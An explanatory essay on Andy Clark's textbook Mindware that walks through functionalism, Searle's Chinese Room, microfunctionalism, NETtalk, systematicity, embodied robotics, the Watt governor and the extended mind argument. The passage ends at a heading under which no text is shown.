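# Andy Clark's Mindware: a textbook account of minds, machines and cognitive science

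## What is Mindware, and does it hold that a program could be a mind?

*Mindware: An Introduction to the Philosophy of Cognitive Science* is a textbook by the British philosopher Andy Clark, whom Penguin Random House describes as a professor of cognitive philosophy at the University of Sussex. In cognitive science, psychologists, neuroscientists, linguists and computer scientists work together to explain how minds work. "Mindware" is Clark's word for whatever in a physical creature makes it think, feel and act for reasons.

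Oxford University Press published the 210-page first edition in 2001 and a 319-page second edition with a 2014 copyright. The 2001 text covers early artificial intelligence, then neural networks, robotics and "Cognitive Technology", and ends, according to a UC San Diego reading guide, with a short chapter titled "(Not Really a) Conclusion". For the second edition, Clark added chapters 9 to 11, on tools as extensions of the mind, enactivism (a family of views on which cognition is a living creature's active engagement with its surroundings), and the brain as a predictor of its own sensory input.

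According to the abstract of the 2001 edition, each chapter first sketches one research tradition and then critically discusses its problems. A confident claim early in a chapter may therefore reflect the tradition's view rather than Clark's. Appendices cover dualism, behaviourism and other background for readers new to philosophy.

### Rules that respect meaning

Chapter 1, "Meat Machines: Mind as Software", starts from the puzzle that the same action can be explained in two ways. When a person hears rain and picks up an umbrella, nerves and muscles explain the movement, but so does the wish to stay dry. Clark calls this the "dual profile" of thinkers, who are entirely physical but whose behaviour makes sense in the light of reasons. In passages quoted in course notes from Rutgers University, he says his main reason for treating thought as computation is that electronic computers are physical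 devices with the same dual profile, and nobody finds them mysterious.

StudySmart's *Summary*, a set of student flashcards on the second edition, lists three developments that made that comparison possible. Logicians worked out how to draw valid conclusions from the form of sentences alone. Alan Turing then showed that a simple machine could carry out such procedures, and engineers later built digital computers that did so at speed. Clark quotes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who saw in these developments "a science of structure and function divorced from material substance".

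A toy case shows how it works. Suppose a machine has a memory for strings of marks, and suppose that:

1. The memory already holds the string R > U.
2. A sensor on the roof writes R into the memory whenever the roof is wet.
3. Whenever the memory holds some string X and also a string X > Y, the machine writes Y.
4. Whenever U appears, a motor raises an umbrella.

When rain falls, the sensor writes R, step 3 matches R with R > U and writes U, and the umbrella goes up. Step 3 responds only to the shapes of the marks. But if we read R as "it is raining", U as "an umbrella is needed" and the arrow as "if... then", the machine has reasoned correctly. It will do so for any strings, because step 3 never leads from truths to a falsehood. The rules for handling the marks are the machine's *syntax*, and what the marks mean is their *semantics*. Clark borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase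 "syntactic engine" for a device whose physical make-up ensures that the way it handles the marks respects what they mean.

R is this machine's (very thin) belief about rain because rain produces R, R together with R > U produces U, and an umbrella follows. The symbol's shape doesn't matter, because one could replace R with Z throughout, sensor included, and everything would run as before. Nor does its material, since ink, voltages or water in pipes would do equally well. Functionalists hold that all mental states are like this: a state is a belief or a pain because of its inputs, its outputs and its links to other states. On that view, a mind is related to a brain roughly as a program is to hardware, and something with no neurons could have a mind.

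Few people would say the umbrella machine has a belief. A functionalist can agree, because the machine lacks nearly all the links that a human belief about rain has. Most of the argument in chapter 2 is about how many links a real belief needs and how finely one has to specify them.

### The symbol system hypothesis and two objections to it

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Class notes from UNC break the idea into four parts: symbols are physical patterns, they combine into complex structures, the system has processes that manipulate those structures, and symbols can represent the processes too. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, people included, will turn out to be such a system, and "sufficient" means that a symbol system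 with the right organisation and enough capacity needs nothing else to be intelligent.

A symbol in Newell and Simon's sense stands for something and has no meaningful parts. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, gives the example of a program that stores a circus as a list: 23 performers, an elephant named CLYDE, a location BIG-TOP. Anyone can read the list as a description of the circus in everyday concepts, and Clark calls such programs *semantically transparent*. On this picture, intelligence "resides at, or close to, the level of deliberative thought". Solving a problem means retrieving stored symbols and transforming them until they meet the conditions for a solution.

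The American philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980 in response to claims about such programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was answering the claim that Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which used stored "scripts" of background knowledge, literally understood the sentences they responded to. Searle imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside hand in characters. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches them by shape and hands back the characters the book prescribes. The rules are good enough that his answers pass for a native speaker's. He can hand out an answer saying that his favourite colour is blue without knowing that it is about colours.

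Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets the argument out roughly like this:

1. Programs are formal: they specify operations on symbols without reference to meaning.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So running a program is never, by itself, enough for having a mind.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He denies only that a program could be what makes a machine think. He accepts that machines can think, since he holds that humans are machines and humans think. He also leaves open that something made of silicon might think, provided it had causal powers equal to those of a brain.

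The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, which the room is meant to support. The most common reply is that Searle is just one component, and that the whole system of man, book and baskets understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Chalmers thinks this confuses two systems that share a location. That seems right, but it only leaves open the possibility that the system understands Chinese, and gives no reason to think it does.

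Searle also has a second argument for premise 3, which depends less on intuitions about rooms. He could read his characters as chess moves, and an onlooker could read them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the shuffling favours one reading. Likewise, R in the umbrella machine might as well mean "the rook is in danger". One could reply that the roof sensor fixes what R means, since rain produces R and rooks don't. Searle calls this the robot reply and rejects it. Chalmers explains that Searle has in mind an internal kind of meaning, which a brain in a vat would still have and which wiring to the outside world can't supply. Anyone who thinks meaning consists of the right links to the world will disagree with Searle here, before Clark's own reply comes up.

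Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had been attacking symbolic AI since 1965 on different grounds. In Clark's summary, Dreyfus held that everyday expertise rests on "holistic similarity recognition" and bodily experience, and that no set of known facts can replace this know-how. For example, a driver sees that a gap in the traffic is wide enough because it looks like many earlier gaps, without consulting a rule about metres and seconds. In a 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus blamed the failure on "the commonsense knowledge problem".

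Searle's objection is broader than Dreyfus's. If Dreyfus is right, trying to write down what a competent person knows is hopeless, but his objection wouldn't apply to a machine that picked up its skills some other way. Searle's objection, if correct, applies to every program, however it got its rules.

### Microfunctionalism

Clark concedes a good deal to Searle. He writes that the thought experiment "strikes a nerve", and that anyone who wants a computer to have mental states, rather than roughly simulate them, will plausibly need more than a program that manipulates semantically transparent symbols. But such programs are only one kind of formal system. Clark asks the reader to imagine a far more detailed description, one that specifies the inner workings as "a web of complex mathematical relations between simple processing units". Neural networks are the obvious example. On this view, which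 Clark calls *microfunctionalism*, having a belief would mean having the right fine-grained web. It is still functionalism, because organisation matters and material doesn't. But the organisation has to match in fine detail, so two systems could give the same answers to the same questions while only one of them understood.

Clark says that "intuitions begin to shift" once we imagine this finer description. That is a thin argument, and Searle's intuitions did not shift. His 1990 article replaces the room with a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who each do the work of one unit in a neural network. They speak only English, so nobody in the gym knows any Chinese. A serial machine can also compute anything that a parallel one can, so the man in the original room could run the network by hand, given enough time. He would still only be following rules, though finer-grained ones.

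Chalmers gives a reason, missing from Clark's remark, why grain should matter. In a symbolic program, the tokens that the rules manipulate also carry the meaning. The token ELEPHANT has no relevant inner structure, so a programmer could relabel it APPLE throughout and lose nothing, just as R could become Z in the umbrella machine. In a neural network, the rules apply to single units and connections, which mean nothing on their own, while patterns of activity across many units carry the meaning. If the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" are exchanged, the network stops working properly, because the make-up of each pattern affects the processing. Chalmers therefore proposes a weaker version of premise 3: manipulating tokens never gives meaning *to those same tokens*. This version still counts against semantically transparent programs, but it leaves open whether low-level manipulation can give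 rise to meaning higher up.

Chalmers supports the weaker premise over Searle's by pointing to the brain. Each neuron fires or stays silent according to physical laws that don't involve meaning, yet brains have thoughts about elephants. So a system can have meaning at a high level even if its low-level parts follow rules that don't involve meaning.

The brain shows only that rule-following is compatible with meaning, and Searle agrees. He even grants that brains are, trivially, computers. His argument needs only the premise that rule-following isn't enough for meaning. He thinks brains have meanings because of their specific biochemistry, much as stomachs digest because of theirs. A computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest pizza, even if it is accurate to the last molecule.

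The remaining disagreement is over whether thinking is more like digesting or more like adding. A simulation of digestion doesn't digest any pizza, but a simulation of adding 7 and 5 does produce 12, and it's hard to say what is missing. Searle holds that even a simulation of thinking about arithmetic falls short of the real thing. This is consistent with the rest of his position, though arithmetic is where that position is hardest to believe. Searle's Chinese room and Chinese gym can't settle the disagreement. If microfunctionalism is true, the men in the gym are doing the work of neurons, so the fact that none of them knows Chinese doesn't show that the whole system doesn't.

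So microfunctionalism survives Searle's argument without defeating it, but it has other problems. Clark points out that a single device can fit several computational descriptions, such as a complex parallel search or a serial step from an input to an output, and that the choice between them depends on the questions we want to answer. That is harmless when the aim is to explain a device, but awkward when the right grain of description is supposed to settle whether the device has a mind, which presumably doesn't depend on anyone's questions.

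Brain chemistry raises a further difficulty. According to the StudySmart cards on the second edition, hormones and other chemicals may affect experience only by changing how information flows through the brain, or the felt quality of mental life may depend on more than information flow. Nobody knows which is correct. In the first case, a microfunctionalist can include the chemistry in the organisation that a mind requires, but fewer things other than brains will then qualify as minds. In the second, microfunctionalism might still explain belief but would fail to explain feeling. Clark therefore gives a conditional yes to whether a program could be a mind. He thinks one with the right fine-grained organisation perhaps could be, though probably not one built from labelled everyday concepts.

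### Modelling a mind and having one

Clark insists on separating two questions about a program that behaves intelligently. Is it a good model of *human* intelligence? And does it, when running, have some real intelligence of its own, possibly of a non-human kind? The answer could be no to the first and yes to the second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, is a poor model of how grandmasters think. The flashcards group it with Watson, which won a television quiz, and PARRY, an early program that imitated a paranoid patient, as cases of only surface resemblance to people. They also include the old question "Does a submarine swim?" A submarine moves through water well enough, but it does so by means that no fish uses.

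Human memory seems to consist of several distinct systems. Much of the evidence for this comes from patients with brain damage, because the divisions do not show in normal behaviour. From such evidence, Clark concludes that nobody is likely to find a good formal model of human thought while ignoring neurophysiology.

Clark sees only a few ways to decide whether a system has real but alien intelligence. One could insist that every genuine thinker must solve problems by the same computational strategies as a human brain. That gives quick verdicts, but it rules out non-human intelligence almost by definition. It also fits poorly with functionalism, which appealed to philosophers partly because it let creatures with a quite different physiology share our mental states. Alternatively, one could wait for a science of cognition mature enough to recognise other ways in which computation might support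 thought. That is surely the best kind of answer, but it leaves the question open until such a science exists.

One could instead judge by overall behaviour, and ask for a broad and flexible range of responses across many demands and situations. Someone can actually apply this test, and it is stricter than Turing's, which required only that a machine pass for human in conversation. Searle would call it behaviourism. In *Dealing in Futures*, a separate paper about folk psychology, Clark himself gives a case that counts against relying on behaviour alone. He imagines discovering that he is a giant look-up table, with a stored output for every possible sequence of inputs. His behaviour would be as rich as ever, but nothing he did would draw on traces of his past experience, and one might reasonably decide that he had no beliefs after all. If that is right, flexible behaviour is good evidence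 of a mind, but strange enough internal workings can outweigh it.

### Where the beliefs are

Microfunctionalism raises a problem for ordinary talk about the mind. One can point to the R in the umbrella machine as its belief about rain, but there may be nothing to point to in a web of numerical relations. That raises the question of whether anyone really believes that it's raining. Chapter 3, "Patterns, Contents, and Causes", is about this problem. In it, Clark compares three assessments of what philosophers call *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions.

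Jerry Fodor is impressed by how well folk psychology works. He remarks that mechanics is no use for finding out where his body will be next Thursday, and that by far the best method is to ask him. Fodor thinks folk psychology works because it is true, in the demanding sense that each belief is an inner symbol that has content and causes behaviour, as R does. For example, an inner symbol meaning "it is raining" combines with a rule about rain and causes the person to go indoors.

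Paul Churchland thinks folk psychology is false. StudySmart's flashcards on this chapter, *Patterns, Contents, and Causes*, list three complaints: it works for only part of normal human mental life, its origin and history are worrying, and it doesn't fit with the rest of science. Clark notes that Churchland still agrees with Fodor that if folk psychology is true, science must find inner items that match the contents and structure of beliefs. Fodor expects science to find them. Churchland thinks neuroscience and neural networks make that extremely unlikely, so he gives up on beliefs.

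Dennett rejects that condition. He says we take the *intentional stance* when we explain a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. We treat it as rational, assume it has information and needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. According to class notes by Protevi (2016), philosophers usually label Dennett an instrumentalist, someone who thinks talk of beliefs is only a useful device. Clark reads him as more of a realist. In Clark's words, the patterns that the stance picks out are "real threads in the fabric of causation", though a pattern needn't be a single item in the head.

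Clark's own contribution is the idea of *scattered causation*, which occurs when it is useful, in explaining something, to treat several physically distinct influences as one force. His example is an economic depression. People say that a depression closed a factory, and they may well be right, even though the depression is not a single object. It consists of things like cancelled orders, banks reluctant to lend, and customers who put off buying a car. A belief might likewise be a real cause whose parts are spread across the brain, and perhaps the body and the world too.

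In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark uses this way of thinking against Churchland, who had inferred that folk psychology is false from the brain's lack of sentence-like structures or anything else matching individual beliefs. Clark replies that people also use sentences to describe protein folding and cooking, but nobody expects to find sentences in the protein or the food. Saying that a man believes the film starts at eleven, when it starts at ten, describes his overall condition in a way that explains why he will be late, however fragmentary the inner causes of that condition are.

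Churchland objects that this defence is too generous. If a theory need only get a few large-scale patterns right, the same defence could rescue alchemy or the nested crystal spheres of old astronomy. Clark answers that folk psychology does make some claims about what is inside people, for example that what they do now often draws on stored information about their past. That claim would be false if people turned out to run on look-up tables, so the theory is refutable in principle. But it runs little risk of refutation, since Clark himself thinks the discoveries that could refute it (look-up tables, radio-controlled puppets) are philosophers' fantasies.

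A harder test comes from another idea in folk psychology, that people often have two reasons for an action and act on only one. A woman might go to the office early to see a colleague, although she also wanted to check her post and would have gone for that alone. If each belief or desire is a separate inner symbol, as Fodor thinks, the difference is clearly that one symbol helped cause the trip and the other didn't. The difference is much less clear if both reasons have scattered and overlapping roots. The depression example helps somewhat, because when economists argue about whether a slump or bad management ruined a firm, they ask what would have happened without one of them. Perhaps one could ask the same about the woman's reasons, but she would have gone anyway, so the answer wouldn't show which reason she acted on.

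## What does the book say neural networks, robots and dynamical systems change?

In chapters 4 to 7, Clark describes research traditions that each drop part of the symbol-processing picture. Connectionists, who model cognition with artificial neural networks, drop the labelled symbols. Roboticists and some vision researchers drop the detailed inner model of the world that the symbols were supposed to describe. The most radical dynamicists, who describe minds with the mathematics of change over time, drop internal representation altogether. In a separate paper, *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, Clark (1998) calls this trend "inner symbol flight". He thinks it is mostly a good thing, but he doesn't give up internal representation entirely.

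### How a network learns from error

A neural network consists of simple units, roughly analogous to neurons, and weights. The weights measure the strength of the connections between units, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. The standard early example is NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. English spelling is a good test because it is only partly regular. For example, the "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have".

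Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave the network seven characters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. For the "c" in "a cat", the seven characters are a space, *a*, a space, *c*, *a*, *t* and a space. Each position has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The resulting 203 input units feed 80 "hidden" units, which feed 26 output units. Most output units stand for features of speech sounds. For this "c", the units for "velar" (made at the back of the mouth) and "stop" should come on, and the unit for "voiced" should stay off.

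Each hidden or output unit adds up what it receives and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$E_i=\sum_j w_{ij}s_j,\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-E_i}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the output of unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $i$. The network has 18,629 adjustable weights (including a threshold for each unit), and they start as small random numbers, so at first it produces nonsense. It improves by *back-propagation*:

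1. Present a window of text and compute the output of every unit.
2. Compare each output unit with its correct value. Suppose "velar" should be 1 but is 0.3. Its error signal is the gap, 0.7, times the slope of the squashing curve at that point, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That comes to about 0.15.
3. Pass the error signals back. Each hidden unit adds up the signals from the output units, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the total by the slope of its own curve.
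4. Change each weight by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from. If a hidden unit's output was 0.9, its weight to "velar" rises by about 0.13. If the hidden unit was silent, the weight stays put.

In practice, Sejnowski and Rosenberg smoothed these changes over many inputs and applied them after each word. Nobody gave the network a rule about the letter "c".

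The training text was 1,024 words of a first-grader's informal speech. The network learned early on to tell vowels from consonants, but it babbled because it used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants. After ten passes through the text its speech was understandable, and after 50 it got 95% of the sounds right. It got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child, without further training, so it had learned a good deal of English pronunciation and hadn't just memorised words. On a list of the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units got stuck at 82%, while one with 120 reached 98%.

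It's hard to say where in the network this knowledge is. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained three networks from different random starting points. The weights ended up completely different, but in all three networks the hidden units' patterns of activity grouped the letters and sounds in nearly the same way, with vowels separate from consonants. This matters for microfunctionalism, the view that having a mind depends on fine-grained organisation. If the three networks contain the same knowledge, individual weights are too fine a grain, and a microfunctionalist should look to patterns of activity instead.

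NETtalk is weaker evidence about people. Sejnowski and Rosenberg themselves thought it too simple to model how children learn to read, since children can already talk by then. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's earlier book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) adds that back-propagation is neurologically implausible, which Clark concedes in a footnote. Stich also complains that connectionists ignored competing symbolic programs that learned to recognise patterns. In comparative studies, these programs were about as accurate as connectionist networks and learned much faster.

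### Systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the best-known objection to connectionism in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and called this the *systematicity* of thought. A symbol system explains it easily, because both thoughts are built from the same three symbols, and a machine that can assemble one string can assemble the other. But a neural network need not be systematic, since one could train it to handle the first sentence but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that somebody might build a systematic network, but they thought it would just be a symbol system made out of units and weights.

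According to Stich, Clark replies in *Associative Engines* that systematicity may come from what a thinker has learned, and not directly from the architecture. Learning a public language, which is itself systematic, may make a child's thoughts systematic. Clark admitted that "a 'might' is not a proof". He pointed out that Fodor himself despaired of using symbols to explain how people revise a belief in light of everything else they know, whereas networks are good at weighing many considerations at once. Clark called the result "at best a standoff". That seems a fair comment on the debate, but it doesn't explain systematicity.

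There is now much better evidence that training can teach neural networks to combine known parts in new ways. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary networks on tasks made from shared parts and tested them on new combinations. The networks succeeded when they were large enough and had enough data, provided that the training tasks covered the range of possibilities well enough. Networks still sometimes fail, and the paper connects these failures to image generators that can't put familiar concepts together. But as of 2026, large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, routinely write working programs to specifications nobody has written before. It's hard to see how they could do so without combining known parts in new ways.

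This seems to support Clark, since a language model is more or less a network plus a systematic public language. But language models also have built-in machinery, which NETtalk lacked, for passing information between different positions in a text, so the architecture may explain some of their success. And in the networks that generalised well, Redhardt and colleagues could recover the separate parts of a task from the hidden units with a simple linear readout. Fodor could take that as a sign that the networks had come to implement something like symbols. Even if he were right, the networks would have learned to do so, as Clark suggested.

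### Vision and robots

NETtalk has no body, and it learns from examples that come with the correct answers. Chapters 5 and 6 cover research on what a brain has to compute when it belongs to an animal that can move around and look again.

David Marr, an influential vision scientist, held in 1982 that the task of vision is to build a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene from two-dimensional images. Clark says the system could then "throw away" the world and work from the model. Researchers in *animate vision* think vision need only guide behaviour, using as little computation as possible. Clark's example is finding his canary yellow coffee cup. Without identifying everything on the desk, he can search for a yellow patch, turn his eyes to it, and run a routine that sends his hand wherever his eyes are pointing. The direction of his gaze marks the cup's position, so his brain doesn't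 have to store it separately. If he later needs to know which way the handle faces, he can look again.

Clark accepts that brains use inner representations. Someone who knows that the car keys are on the kitchen table presumably has some inner state that stands for this. But he concludes that brains mostly use *action-oriented* representations. In a robot built by Maja Mataric, for example, the representation of a place is also a routine that would move the robot there from its present position, so no separate planner has to consult a map. An *action-neutral* representation is more like a street map, which serves many purposes but leaves the traveller to work out a route. Clark suspects that truly action-neutral representations are rare in nature and arrive with public language.

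Rodney Brooks at MIT applied the same thinking to whole robots. He built them in layers, each running from sensors to motors. One layer might keep the robot from bumping into things, while another made it wander. No central model coordinated them. In a review of Clark's book *Being There*, Hooker (1998) describes an even simpler robot that seeks light. It has two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When a lamp is on the robot's left, the left sensor gets more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the robot swings left towards the lamp.

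Barbara Webb's robot cricket shows how much such couplings can do. A female cricket finds a male of her own species by walking towards his song. Webb's model does this without the stages an engineer might use: locating the sounds, comparing each with a stored template, and planning a route to the right one. A cricket's ears are in its front legs, as cs4fn's *Life in the Undergrowth* explains, and an air tube inside the body joins them. Sound therefore reaches each eardrum twice, from outside and through the tube. At the pitch of the male's song, the two waves reinforce each other on the side nearer to him and partly cancel on the far side. The neuron for the nearer ear therefore gets a stronger input and fires first, and the female turns towards that side. The neurons respond to the start of each chirp and need a gap to recover, so a song with the wrong rhythm doesn't steer her reliably,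 and she doesn't have to recognise and reject other species' songs.

Webb built a wheeled robot on these principles, with microphones and an electronic substitute for the tube, and it moved to a loudspeaker playing cricket song. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, say that the main aim of a decade of building such robots was to understand how neural circuits control behaviour. A working robot shows that a mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour, though real crickets might use a more complicated one. It also shows that one can't infer from an animal's success at a task that it has a rich inner model.

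### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a much stronger conclusion from an eighteenth-century machine part. Engineers needed steam engines to run at a constant speed although the load and the boiler pressure kept changing. James Watt's governor, the standard example in discussions of dynamics and the mind, does this as follows:

1. The engine turns a flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle.
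2. If the load drops, the engine speeds up. The spindle turns faster and the arms swing outwards and up.
3. The rising arms partly close a valve, so less steam reaches the engine.
4. The engine slows, the arms sink, and the valve opens again.

Van Gelder gives this equation for the angle $\theta$ between the arms and the vertical:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=(n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta-r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

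The left side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right is the outward push from spinning, where $\omega$ is the engine speed and $n$ is a gearing constant. The second is the pull of gravity $g$ on arms of length $l$. The third is friction at the hinges, which grows with how fast the arms swing. Without this friction, the arms would keep swinging.

At a given spindle speed, the arms settle where their acceleration and velocity are both zero. If the spindle turns fast enough to lift the arms, this gives $\cos\theta=g/(l(n\omega)^2)$. With arms 0.4 metres long and the spindle turning at 7 radians per second, $\cos\theta$ is 0.5 and the arms settle at 60 degrees. At 8 radians per second they would settle at about 67 degrees, with the valve further closed. But the spindle speed won't stay at 8, because the valve has moved. A second equation describes how the engine speed changes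 with the valve setting, which depends on $\theta$. So each system constantly alters the conditions under which the other changes, which dynamicists call *coupling*.

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets out van Gelder's contrast between Watt's governor and a computational one. The computational governor would measure the engine speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate an adjustment, make it, and repeat. Its parts would pass each other representations of speed and pressure. Watt's governor has no such steps, and van Gelder denies that its arm angle represents the engine speed, for two reasons. The angle controls the speed as well as being controlled by it. It also matches the speed only when the system has settled, whereas the governor does its most important work when the system hasn't. Van Gelder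 concludes that cognition, too, may be the evolution of a dynamical system, with no need for computation or internal representation.

Neither reason is very strong. A car's speedometer affects the car's speed, through the driver, and still represents it. A gauge that lags behind is still a representation, though a poor one. Van Gelder's stronger argument is that the equations already describe how angle and speed are related, so calling the angle a representation explains nothing further.

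Even so, we may learn little about minds from the governor. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, points out that a Turing machine defines a class of systems, so one can prove whether something belongs to it. The governor is just an example, and nobody has said what would make a brain relevantly similar to it. Eliasmith also thinks van Gelder gets a "noncomputational" alternative by defining computation too narrowly, as the manipulation of symbols. Connectionists regard their networks as both dynamical systems and computers. Van Gelder's showcase model describes how motivation and preference drive eating, and its developers likewise said that an underlying neural system carried out its computations. When van Gelder considers language and other hard cases, he reintroduces representations as stable states or trajectories of a dynamical system. Eliasmith finds the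 result nearly indistinguishable from connectionism.

Wheeler, who sides with van Gelder, answers part of this. If a device computes whenever its behaviour fits some mathematical function, then the governor computes, but so does almost everything else, and the claim that the mind is a computer becomes too weak to explain anything. That is a good reply to people who count everything as computing, but it doesn't address NETtalk, whose hidden units sort vowels from consonants in a way that helps explain why it pronounces words correctly.

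### Problems that seem to need representation

Clark's main reply to van Gelder dates from a 1994 paper with Josefa Toribio. They argued that the dynamicists' examples are too easy, because the governor is always attached to its engine and the robot cricket turns only while a song is playing. Other problems are *representation-hungry*. Some concern things that are absent or don't exist, such as next year's holiday, so there is nothing present for the thinker to be coupled to. Others involve grouping things, such as the valuable objects in a room, when a coin, a painting and a signed letter share no look, sound or other simple physical feature that could drive a simple response. Both kinds of problem seem to need inner states that stand in for what the senses don't supply.

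Clark (2005), in *Beyond the Flesh*, finds this argument "less compelling than I once believed". He now thinks it failed to distinguish reasoning about something absent from reasoning without close interaction with one's surroundings. Someone designing a barn door may sketch it, lay a small stick on the drawing to try out a strut, see how it looks, and move the stick. The door doesn't exist yet, but the designer is as closely coupled to the drawing as a tennis player is to the ball, and under far less time pressure. Clark calls such props *surrogate situations*. The paper's title comes from the mole cricket, which digs a horn-shaped burrow that makes its song far louder than its body alone could. He suggests that drawings, models and words do something similar for human thought. In chapter 8 of *Mindware*, he also looks to tools for a link between embodied skill and abstract thought.

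The barn door shows that reasoning about absent things needn't happen entirely in the head. It is much less clear that such reasoning can happen without representation, because the drawing is a representation and helps only someone who takes it as standing for a door. In an experiment Clark cites, Judy DeLoache let children aged two to three watch someone hide a toy in a model room, then asked them to find the real toy in the matching place in a real room. They did better with a flat picture than with a scale model, and better with the model when it was behind glass. DeLoache's explanation is that the more ways a child can interact with the model, the harder it is to use it as a symbol. If so, close coupling to a prop can get in the way of using it to think about something else. People can also plan a beach holiday with their eyes shut. Clark mentions the reply that imagination reuses the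 brain's machinery for perceiving and acting. That may well be true, but using that machinery to imagine an absent beach sounds a lot like having an inner representation of it.

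## What do tools and prediction add to the book's picture of the mind?

A cricket finds her mate with a few neurons and an air tube. People respond quickly to their surroundings too, but they also fill in tax returns and prove theorems. In chapter 8 of *Mindware*, "Cognitive Technology", Clark asks how brains that evolved for quick bodily responses manage this. His answer is that they do it with the help of external tools. In a passage that the UC San Diego reading guide reproduces, he writes that humans "deploy non-biological wideware (instruments, media, notations)" to complement what the brain does, and that the combination solves problems quite differently from "the naked brain".

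### Wideware

Long multiplication is a standard example. With pencil and paper, someone who knows the tables up to 9 × 9 can work out 46 × 73 like this:

1. 3 × 6 = 18, so write 8 and carry 1. 3 × 4 = 12, plus 1 is 13. The first row reads 138.
2. Start a second row one column further left. 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4. 7 × 4 = 28, plus 4 is 32. The row reads 322 and stands for 3,220.
3. Add the two rows to get 3,358.

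Each step takes at most a remembered product and a small addition, and "7 times 6 is 42" is the sort of association that a neural network learns easily. The hard part of doing the sum in your head is remembering 138 while working out 3,220. Writing on paper removes that difficulty, and the columns show which digits are tens and which are hundreds.

People use the world in this way even when they are in a hurry. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's research on Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio found that players often press the button to find out *whether* a shape will fit. They call this an *epistemic action*, one that changes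 the world to make a problem easier to think about.

If tools made humans clever, how were humans clever enough to invent them? Clark calls this the "paradox of active stupidity". He suggests that a fairly small difference in the brain was enough for the first simple tools and words, and that each later generation grew up with better ones and used them to invent more. This explanation isn't circular, because the first inventors didn't need a modern mathematician's abilities. But Clark doesn't say much about what the original difference was. It can't have been trivial, because chimpanzees who grow up among human tools and words don't develop the abilities of human adults.

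Clark also draws on *neural constructivism*, the view that a child's experience influences which connections the brain grows as well as the strengths of existing ones. A child who spends years with digits and columns would then develop circuits that suit them. So brains and tools fit each other both because people designed the tools for brains and because brains develop while using the tools.

### Otto's notebook

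All of this is compatible with saying that the brain does the thinking and the paper merely helps. Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers deny this in their 1998 article. They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument is roughly this:

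1. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
2. Inga already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, because the information in her memory was ready to play this role.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him, in every respect that matters.
4. Being inside the head isn't in itself a respect that matters.
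5. So Otto already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and his belief is partly in the notebook.

Premise 4 reflects the *parity principle*: if we would count a process as cognitive in the head, we should also count it as cognitive outside the head. Premise 3 limits the argument to tools like Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, consults easily and trusts without question. An encyclopedia in the public library doesn't contain anyone's beliefs by this standard.

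Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is at the address in his notebook even before he looks it up. On another view, he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. They reply that this adds a pointless step, because Otto uses the notebook routinely throughout the day, and we don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto who has the same brain state but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin will walk to 51st Street, so they conclude that his belief differs from Otto's, although the two are identical inside the skin.

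This argument is a bit awkward for a microfunctionalist like Clark, because the notebook is a list of labelled everyday concepts and, at a fine grain, is nothing like Inga's hippocampus. Perhaps he can say that the fine-grained organisation of Otto's brain makes Otto a thinker, while a much coarser functional role settles what he believes. That is consistent, but it means that the right grain depends on the question.

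### Is the notebook only a tool?

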